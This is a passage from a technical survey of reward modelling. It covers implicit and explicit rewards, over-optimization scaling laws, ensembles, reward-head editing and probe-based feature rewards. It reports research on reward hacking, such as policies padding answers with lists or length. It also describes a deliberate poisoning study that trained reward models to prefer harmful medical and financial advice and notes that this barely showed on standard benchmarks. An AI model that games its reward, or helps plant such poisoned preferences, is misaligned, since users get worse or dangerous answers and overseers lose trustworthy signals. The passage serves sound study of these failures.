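| UltraFeedback | 80.5 | 78.8 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

On in-distribution data, the two kinds of reward were equally accurate on average. On out-of-distribution data, the explicit reward was more accurate for all nine combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

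Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also used Gemma 2B to test each change separately. For a *prompt shift*, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same people had judged. For a *response shift*, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. Across all their shifts, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

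The explicit and DPO models had the same data, loss and starting model, but different training settings. The explicit models made one pass over the data, and the DPO models made two at a fifth of the learning rate. Lin and colleagues chose these settings for their accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. That was reasonable, but other settings might have generalized better. The implicit reward also scored higher on some individual test sets. For example, after training on Chatbot Arena, the 2B model's implicit reward scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning category, compared with 62.0% for its explicit reward.

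They then tested whether the difference affects a policy. In each round of *iterative DPO*, the policy generates eight responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on that pair. Before the first round, the policy won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. After two rounds, it won 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

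### Why an implicit reward depends on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, confirmed part of this result and explained it. Their explanation is easiest to follow with one-word responses and a frozen backbone. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No". A language model's output head has one weight vector u for each token, and the difference between the two log probabilities is

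log π(Yes) − log π(No) = (u_Yes − u_No) · h,

where h is the hidden state after the prompt. Training on this pair therefore changes only u_Yes and u_No. If the test responses are "Sure" and "Nope", the difference between their log probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, so they have equal implicit rewards. The model is at chance on them however long it trains.

A training step on an explicit head changes the reward of a new response by

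ηp × h(new) · [h(chosen) − h(rejected)],

where η is again the step size and p the probability of the wrong preference. No particular token appears in this formula. If the hidden state after "Sure" resembles the one after "Yes", the reward for "Sure" rises too.

With longer responses, an implicit reward can even rank paraphrases in the wrong order, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both kinds of reward to score agreement higher. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit reward ranked agreement higher every time, while the implicit reward did so about 2% of the time.

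They then trained both kinds on real datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and training all the weights. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
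| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Another math dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit reward handles new wording much better, but the third row shows that it isn't better on all OOD data. That row also conflicts with one of Lin and colleagues' results. Their 2B model, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning category with the explicit reward and 71.7% with the implicit one. The two papers used different base models and partly different tests, and neither explains the reversal. So there is good evidence that the explicit reward copes better with new wording, but whether it also copes better with new subjects is unsettled.

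The newer benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) doesn't resolve this because it compares published models trained on different data. Four explicit reward models scored between 62% and 70% on it, and a DPO model's implicit reward scored 55%.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that a policy has to learn to write good responses while a reward model only has to recognize them. They trained a policy and a reward model to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The results count against the rival explanation, because the policy's implicit reward was correct on 99.3% of new cases even though the policy never generated a valid route.

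### Harmful feedback in three places

All of these comparisons test how far a standard transfers when the feedback is right. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash deliberately made the feedback wrong. They wrote prompts asking for advice, paired a sound answer with a plausible but harmful one of similar length for each prompt, and labeled the harmful answer as preferred. In one prompt, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound answer tells the parent to have a doctor see the child that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

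They used 1,000 such pairs, all medical or all financial, in three ways:

- to continue training two published reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B
- to train the underlying chat models with DPO
- to fine-tune the same chat models on the harmful answers alone

A different language model wrote the 799 pairs in the test set, which cover eight fields, including law, sports and home safety. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model favored the harmful answer.

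| Model family | Training pairs | Chat model, before | Supervised | DPO | Reward model, before | Reward model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Medical | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 0 | 87.6 |
| Llama | Financial | 24.8 | 56.1 | 71.2 | 0 | 97.6 |
| Qwen | Medical | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen | Financial | 22.5 | 47.4 | 30.9 | 0 | 95.7 |

(The paper also reports 95.5% for the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs, but its results for the eight fields average 97.6%.) The reward models changed most in every row. On Llama, DPO had more effect than supervised training, but on Qwen it had much less.

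### Compression and rotation

Puri and Prakash found two changes in the reward models' final hidden states, at the token from which the head computes the score. They also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labeled as preferred, to separate the effects of harmful content from those of narrow training in general.

The reward is the dot product of the head and the hidden state, so it equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. An angle below 90° gives a positive reward. The table shows the angles and rewards for the Llama reward model.

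| Training | Angle between sound and harmful answers | Angle from head to sound answers | Angle from head to harmful answers | Average reward, harmful minus sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 27.6° | 77.9° | 92.8° | −37.1 |
| Politeness | 4.0° | 89.9° | 91.1° | −3.0 |
| Harmful medical | 3.5° | 90.0° | 89.0° | +2.6 |
| Harmful financial | 4.0° | 90.3° | 88.9° | +3.6 |

The first change is *compression*, in which the two kinds of answer end up with almost the same hidden state and their rewards move close together. This also happened in the control, so it doesn't require harmful content. The second change, which occurred only with harmful training, is a small *rotation* that aligns harmful answers more closely with the head than sound ones and reverses the ranking. The hidden states are about 145 units long and the head about 1, so a cosine difference of 0.018 produces the reward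 difference of 2.6 in the third row.

Compression came before the reversal in preferences. After 10 of the 63 training steps on medical pairs, the difference between the Llama model's two angles to the head had shrunk by about 70%, but the model favored the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs. Preferences don't always reverse this way, however. In the Llama chat model, DPO widened the angle between sound and harmful answers from 19° to more than 50° while making harmful answers more likely.

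Part of the compression might come from the training loss. Puri and Prakash added a reward-centering penalty, which keeps rewards near zero, with a coefficient of 0.01. The penalty's usual form is 0.01 × (r_chosen + r_rejected)². The original model gave sound answers an average reward of about 30, so a pair of them would incur a penalty of about 36, while the preference loss on a pair with equal rewards is 0.69. Early training would mostly push all rewards toward zero. Repeating the control without the penalty would test this.

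The head was free to change but rotated by less than half a degree, so nearly all of the learning happened in the backbone. The low learning rate and short training may partly explain this. None of the runs trained only the head, so the experiment doesn't show how far the harmful preference would spread if the backbone were frozen.

### How fair is the comparison?

The reward models and chat models received the same pairs, but they differed in other ways that affect the result.

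The reward models and chat models were scored differently. A reward model favors the answer to which it gives the higher reward. For the chat models, Puri and Prakash compared the two answers' average log probability per token. This differs from DPO's implicit reward, which subtracts the reference model's log probabilities. Suppose the sound answer starts at −1.00 per token and the harmful one at −1.30, and DPO moves them to −1.20 and −1.25. By average log probability, the model still favors the sound answer, but by implicit reward it favors the harmful one, whose log probability rose by 0.05 while the sound answer's fell by 0.20. The DPO columns may therefore understate how many preferences training reversed.

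The chat and reward models also started from different points. The chat models already assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in about a quarter of pairs. The reward models never scored it higher, because they had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. That earlier training makes their reversal more striking, but it may also have made the reversal easier. A model that already ranks advice in every field along one direction needs only a small rotation to reverse all its rankings at once, and a chat model may have no such direction. The experiment shows how easily a finished reward model can change, but it doesn't show how a new one would learn from these pairs.

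The order of the methods changes again if we look at behavior. The DPO-trained Llama model gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts at open-ended questions unrelated to the training fields. Supervised training produced misaligned answers in 1.2% to 8% of attempts, although it had shifted the Llama model's preferences less than DPO had. This fits the experiment with routes through a network, where the effects on ranking and writing also differed. A reward model only scores text, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the reversed reward models, so the harm those models could do to a policy remains an inference. Most configurations were also run only once.

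### Broad transfer cuts both ways

An explicit reward can carry a standard over to differently worded responses because its updates depend on hidden states. The update formula does not depend on whether the label was right, so harmful standards can carry over as well as correct ones, which is consistent with the results for both kinds of feedback.

Reversing every label has an exactly symmetric effect on a head trained from zero weights on frozen features. Each difference vector d becomes −d, so the loss at w equals the original loss at −w, and training ends at the negative of the weights that correct labels would have produced. A head that would have been 80% accurate on legal questions is then 20% accurate, while one that transferred poorly and would have reached 55% drops only to 45%. The better a placement generalizes from correct labels, the more damage reversed labels do. The symmetry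 is only approximate if the backbone is trainable or the model has learned an earlier standard.

The eight fields in Puri and Prakash's test differ in subject and vocabulary, but the contrast between sound and harmful advice is the same in all of them. An explicit reward should transfer well across that kind of change. The preference for harmful answers weakened on material that was less like advice. The Llama reward models were also given pairs of answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They favored the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training.

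Real feedback is rarely reversed outright. The politeness control is closer to an ordinary mistake, because it rewarded the politer of two answers that showed roughly equal care, and the politer answers also tended to be longer and less specific. After this training, the Llama reward model favored harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, up from none. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the same 1,000 pairs raised this to 19.4%. Full fine-tuning also spread the harmful medical preference slightly further, to 92.6% of pairs versus 87.6% with LoRA.

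A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the harmful training. On RewardBench 2, the Llama reward models trained on harmful pairs lost about 5 points overall and still scored higher than the original Qwen reward model. Their accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 7 to 11 points, a clearer sign but still far from a reversal. The harmful training was obvious when the models were tested on pairs of sound and harmful advice from fields outside the training data.

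## How optimization exploits learned rewards

Puri and Prakash deliberately put a harmful standard into their reward models. Ordinary preference training leaves smaller errors in a reward model. These may do little harm while the model only ranks test pairs, but they matter much more once developers select or train a policy for high scores.

### Why test accuracy is not enough

Suppose a reward model's score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On random pairs, this model picks the better response 75% of the time, which is typical of real reward models. In best-of-16 sampling, the winning response has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25. With 405 responses, the averages are 4.2 and 2.1. The gap arises because a response can score highly through either high quality or a favorable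 error, and choosing the highest score selects for both.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this form, quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, so something else must explain why quality eventually falls. The paper attributes the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

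A reward model can have high test accuracy despite such errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the highest possible score but makes the response worthless. Only 0.2% of random test pairs include such a response, so these pairs barely affect accuracy. But best-of-16 sampling selects such a response for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-405 for 33%. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to use the trick in every response.

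### How far each method moves the policy

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, it has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor under the new policy:

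KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

This assumes no ties. When the policy can repeat a response, the formula gives an upper bound.

| n | KL (in nats, using natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 405 | 5.0 |
| 8,192 | 8.0 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely. An answer the policy would write once in a trillion attempts remains practically impossible under best-of-405. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so small increases in probability compound. Making the one-in-a-trillion answer certain would take a KL of about 28. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty.

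But KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning increased KL far more for the same improvement, and changes that affect neither a policy's score nor its quality can also increase KL. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the two looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in quality.

### The original scaling laws

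Measuring over-optimization would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model instead, as the GRM tests later did. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90% of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score followed

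- d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The α term describes the initial improvement and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. Under the best-of-n law, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning law, it takes about 7.4 times the KL at the peak to lose the whole gain.

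The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly under optimization against them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

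A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the best achievable tradeoff between gold score and KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If developers split a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the law predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

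### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the qualities of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the improvement in average quality is at most

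σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both the amount of optimization and the amount of data limit how much a policy can improve. A policy that stays within a KL of K can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even if it is optimized on the true quality of every response. The comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average. The comparisons give no information about the remaining responses, so the policy can't do better by choosing among them.

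The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies about 6.2 more nats, whatever p is. If p is 1, this 500-fold increase in data raises the limit on quality by only about 40%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score it reached in best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these scores, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy. A straight line in M explained only around half. But log M without the square root fit almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The experiments clearly show diminishing returns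 from more data, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Reweighting the 8,192 responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning gave similar results. The experiments involved no policy training or human judgments.

The theory treats responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about other responses. Real reward models generalize through shared features, and where feedback is applied affects which features they use. The proof that the limit is nearly achievable also assumes an ideal reward, equal to the expected quality given the comparisons. Its scores are right on average however hard a policy optimizes them. The new law therefore describes how high quality can get but, unlike the older law, not how it falls.

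### What can go wrong in each placement

A separate reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can keep exploiting the same error. If the reward model is a linear head on frozen features, each additional unit of a feature earns the same reward. Doubling a stylistic feature therefore doubles the reward for it, even if people stopped valuing the increase much earlier. A reward model with all its weights trained could learn where the benefit ends, but training them can also distort the features and introduce new errors.

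Activation editing can over-optimize a learned value function within a single response, as it did in Ashrafi and colleagues' experiments.

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and never scores the responses the policy currently writes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings that allowed different amounts of KL divergence. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

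For all three losses, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. When the settings allowed a lot of KL, summary quality peaked after only about a quarter of the data and then declined. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration. The formula Gao and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning also fit these curves well, though a quadratic in √KL fit about equally well.

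Monitoring the implicit reward would not have revealed the over-optimization. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had no visible relationship to summary quality. A length penalty changed which KL levels gave the best results but didn't prevent over-optimization.

The cause may differ from that in reinforcement learning. The DPO loss does not prevent a policy from moving probability to responses that nobody judged, as the ibuprofen example showed. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme case with three possible responses, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that writes A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 0.5% of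 the time each and C 99% of the time.

They confirmed that this can happen in a small simulation with a single preference pair. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Nothing had selected those sequences for a high score, so "exploitation" describes DPO's problem only loosely. For the same reason, correcting a separate reward model's scores can't help here. Fixing the problem requires feedback on those sequences or a loss that keeps their probability down.

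### Why ensembles share errors

If different reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should make each error harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five reward models. The models in some groups came from separate pretraining runs, while those in other groups shared a pretrained backbone and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

When one reward model chose the best of n responses, models with the same backbone also overrated its choices, while those from other pretraining runs gave them much lower scores. This gap remained with larger models. The table shows how often the summary chosen using 3-billion-parameter reward models beat one from the original policy, as judged by a larger reward model.

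| Scores used to choose the summary | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3 |
| Average of five with the same backbone | 87.3 |
| Average of five with different backbones | 90.0 |

In reinforcement learning, quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different backbones. A separate language model that had not seen the ensemble's preference data detected more drops in quality than the larger reward model, which had been trained on that data. Experiments whose gold model shares training data with the proxies may therefore underestimate over-optimization.

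Ensembling reward models with different backbones did not prevent every kind of reward hacking. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant responses were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summarization models trained for general quality wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the original. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote brief summaries that left out numbers, which reduces the risk of getting one wrong. In each case, the members of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements.

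Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors matter. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2. In best-of-n sampling, the remaining error can inflate the winner's expected score by up to √(2v log n), apart from any constant offset for the prompt, where v bounds the spread of the averaged error.

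Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal the errors they share. If all of them overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or fact checks.

This is a particular problem for small heads. A linear head with a weight penalty has a single optimum, so five heads trained on the same frozen features and preference pairs end up identical. Heads that read different layers or learn from different data can disagree, but they still depend on the same backbone. Consistent with this, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA-trained reward models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

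### Removing a hack from the reward head

Developers who already know how a reward model fails can try to correct only its head. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of known failures, and a method for removing them without gradient training. The benchmark contains 1,203 pairs of responses in 13 categories. In each pair, one response is sound and the other has a flaw that a reward model might overlook or even reward.

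Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Lawyers wrote or revised the sound responses, and a language model added one flaw to each while keeping its length and structure. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test and the removal of appropriate caveats ("hedge stripping"). The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

Eight published reward models preferred the sound response in 68% to 84% of test pairs overall, but results were much worse in some categories. A 3B reward model trained with GRM, which keeps the language-model head to preserve features, averaged 74% but preferred the sound response in only 21% of the hedge-stripping pairs. Preserving features evidently did not stop it from preferring unjustified certainty.

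HARVE then edits each reward model as follows:

1. Choose the three or four legal categories in which the model does worst on a small training set, with about 20 pairs per category.
2. In each category, keep only the pairs in which it scores the flawed response higher.
3. Average the hidden state of the flawed response minus that of the sound one over these pairs, and scale the result to length 1. This is the category's hacking direction.
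4. Construct the matrix P that projects a vector onto the space spanned by these directions.
5. Replace the head w with w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the head in the ibuprofen example has weights (1, 1) on care and manner, and flawed responses differ from sound ones in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), with less care and more manner. The head scores flawed responses 0.2 higher for each unit of distance in that direction. At α = 1, the edited head is (1.12, 0.84) and scores flawed and sound responses equally. At α = 1.25, it is (1.15, 0.80) and scores the sound response higher. The probability of preferring the careful answer rises from 0.50 to 0.56 on the legal pair and stays at 0.80 on the medical one.

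Liu and colleagues describe the method as removing hacking directions, but they chose values of α between 1.10 and 2.50. Values above 1 reverse the head's preference along each hacking direction. This reversal can make the head prefer sound responses, whereas only removing the directions would leave the average training pair tied. It also makes the head penalize good responses that lie in the same direction.

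Liu and colleagues report average gains in the targeted categories of 21.1 percentage points over the original reward models and 13.7 over the better of two fine-tuning baselines. Averaging the results they list for individual models gives larger gains of 24.0 and 16.6 points. For five of the eight models, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the sound or correct response. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, math and safety.

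| Reward model | Targeted categories, before → after | Other categories, before → after | RM-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM 3B | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
| InternLM2 20B | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

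Liu and colleagues write that accuracy in the other categories rose for all eight models, but their results show it fell for three. Some RM-Bench averages also hide sizable losses. The GRM model's accuracy on math fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and a 0.6B Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. They also used RM-Bench scores in choosing α, so that benchmark isn't a fully independent test.

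The fine-tuning baselines updated the backbone through LoRA and kept the head fixed, so comparing them with HARVE is close to comparing two placements. They used the same benchmark training pairs as HARVE, mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs. The better baseline scored higher than HARVE outside the targeted categories for five of the eight models. But the baselines were only lightly trained, and for some models the training changed accuracy in the targeted categories by only about two points. A stronger fine-tuning run might have narrowed HARVE's lead.

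Refitting the head on the same pairs would have been a more informative baseline. With only one hacking direction, HARVE changes the head almost exactly as a gradient step on the misjudged pairs would. The gains may therefore mainly show that correcting the head works, as it did for Kirichenko and colleagues' bird classifiers, rather than that projection is better than training.

Liu and colleagues did not use the edited reward models to select responses or train a policy. The edit corrects failures that developers have already found, and optimization could still exploit others. An error in the backbone would also remain if the head had no other feature it could use to correct it.

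### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model could instead change along with the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* does this with a method called R2M, which saves the policy's final hidden states as the policy generates a response. A small attention module extracts information from these states and mixes it with the reward model's own hidden state. The reward head then scores the mixture. The policy's share of the mixture starts at zero and grows to at most 30% or 40%.

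After each policy update, R2M trains only the attention module and the head. It needs no new human labels because, for each prompt, it treats the response with the highest reward as preferred to the one with the lowest and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to that pair. A second loss term spreads out the scores within each group of responses so that reinforcement learning still has differences to learn from. Those differences nearly disappeared with Xie and colleagues' 8B probe.

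The table shows win rates, in percent, for policies trained with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. The chat policy is Llama 3 8B, tested on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length. The summarization policy is a 2.8B Pythia model, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with reference summaries.

| Reward model during training | Chat | Summarization |
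|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Trained on more preference pairs beforehand, then fixed | 30.5 | 67.3 |
| Only the head updated | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 81.6 |

R2M did best on both tasks. Updating only the head helped in chat but lowered the summarization score by more than eight points, so light updates are not necessarily safe. Adding the policy's hidden states without training the new module worsened results on both tasks, and replacing those states with random noise had a similar effect in chat.

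R2M's reward models also became better at predicting preferences, with accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rising from 72.3% to 77.4% or 78.6%, depending on the policy. This is surprising because the training labels came from the reward model's own scores. If a reward model overrates apologies, its highest-scoring response will often contain one, and training on that label strengthens the error. The policy's hidden states may supply information that makes the labels more accurate, but they won't necessarily correct a shared error.

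Policies trained with R2M reached higher rewards and moved further from the reference model than those trained with a fixed reward model, a pattern that over-optimization can also produce. The higher win rates and the Llama policy's shorter answers suggest that the extra movement was useful. But those win rates also come from language models, and the paper has no gold-score curve showing whether quality would fall with longer training.

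### A test with equal pressure

These experiments can't establish which placement is most easily exploited, because they applied very different amounts of optimization pressure to different placements. Aouad and colleagues ranked up to 8,192 responses with fully trained reward models, Rafailov and colleagues varied the KL divergence allowed by DPO, and Liu and colleagues applied no optimization pressure to their edited heads.

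Researchers could use best-of-n sampling to compare a head trained on frozen features, a whole reward model and a DPO policy. They would train all three on the same pairs, starting from the same backbone, and use each to score the same pool of responses, taking the DPO policy's implicit reward as its score. The amount of selection would then be the same for all three at a given n. People or an independently trained evaluator could judge the top-scoring responses, and plotting their quality against n would show where it peaks for each method and how quickly it declines.

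Lin and colleagues' iterative DPO experiment, in which explicit and implicit rewards each chose among eight responses, comes closest to the needed test for two of these placements. But with best-of-8, the chosen responses have a KL of only 1.2, and the experiment had just two rounds. A best-of-n test also wouldn't show what happens in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to write responses that never appeared in the original pool. Testing that would require separate training runs against the frozen head and the whole reward model, with quality measured throughout.

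## Using a model's own features as its reward

Developers can fit a probe to the hidden states of the model they want to train, and use the probe's score as the reward. They hope the hidden states contain information that the model's answers don't. For example, a model may write a false date while a probe on its hidden states gives that date a high chance of being wrong.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, used this approach to reduce false claims in a chat model's answers. Goodfire's companion article of the same title suggests three reasons a model might not use what its own features encode. Models also learn to write fiction, so a prompt may not make clear that the user wants facts. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident errors. The part of the network that checks facts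 may also have little influence on the part that writes the answer.

### Whose activations the probe reads

Let q be a fixed probe that scores better behavior higher, and let h(x, y) be the hidden state that the model being trained (the *student*) computes for prompt x and response y. Developers can use the probe in training in several ways.

They can put it in the loss, for example by subtracting λq(h(x, y)). The gradient then passes through the probe into the weights that compute h. They can also use q(h(x, y)) as a reinforcement learning reward. The update for a response is then roughly proportional to

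[q(h(x, y)) − average score of the group] × ∇ log π(y|x).

Here the score is just a number, so no gradient passes through the probe. But training changes the weights that compute h, so the same response can get a different score later. To prevent that, developers can run a frozen copy of the starting model on the student's response and compute the score from its hidden state h₀(x, y) instead of h.

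| Where the score enters training | Hidden states the probe reads | Gradient passes through the probe | Score of a given response can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Student's | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | Student's | No | Yes |
| Reward | Frozen copy's | No | No |

These differences matter because models can learn to score well on a probe without changing in the way its designers intended. When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the student can raise its score only by changing what it writes. The copy and the probe then form an ordinary reward model, a small head on frozen features, which a policy can over-optimize like any other.

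Using a frozen copy also sacrifices part of the original aim, because its hidden states show what the starting model computes when it reads a response, which may differ from what the student computed when writing it. This difference matters little for false claims, since a claim's truth doesn't depend on who reads it, but it would matter more for honesty. If one student believes a sentence and another doesn't, but both write it in answer to the same prompt, the frozen copy gives both the same reward.

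### How RLFR works

Prasad and colleagues call their method *reinforcement learning from feature rewards* (RLFR). They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google, in these steps:

1. Gemma writes long answers to factual questions from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts in fields such as medicine, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the checkable claims and labels each one with the help of web search.
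2. Two monitoring probes learn from these labels. One finds the tokens that make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
3. When the monitor flags a claim, the student gets it back in a separate context. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a reply to match.
4. Two reward probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the probability that the reply resolved the error. They also learned from Gemini's labels, and during training they read the frozen copy of Gemma.
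5. Reinforcement learning makes replies with higher rewards more likely, over 360 training steps.

The reward in the last step is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for whether the reply is legible and one for whether it stays on topic. An off-topic reply therefore gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a student could learn to always retract. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues adjusted the rewards during training to aim for 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

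Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the replies directly with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, while computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

The probes are also useful after training. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 replies. A majority vote decides between retracting and correcting, and the reward probe then picks the best reply of the chosen kind. The system inserts that reply into the answer, and the policy continues from there.

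### Where the 58% comes from

With all of these parts in place, the number of hallucinations fell by 58%. The total has three sources.

| Source | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later errors | 35 |
| Replies resolve individual errors, after subtracting any they add | 13 |

So if the original model would have made 100 false claims, 42 would remain.

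Only the first 10 points come from a change in how the policy writes without help. They are the best evidence of generalization, because the training rewarded only replies about flagged claims, never the long answers. Learning to repair errors evidently made the policy somewhat less likely to make them. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it did not reduce errors by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall answer quality seems not to have changed much.

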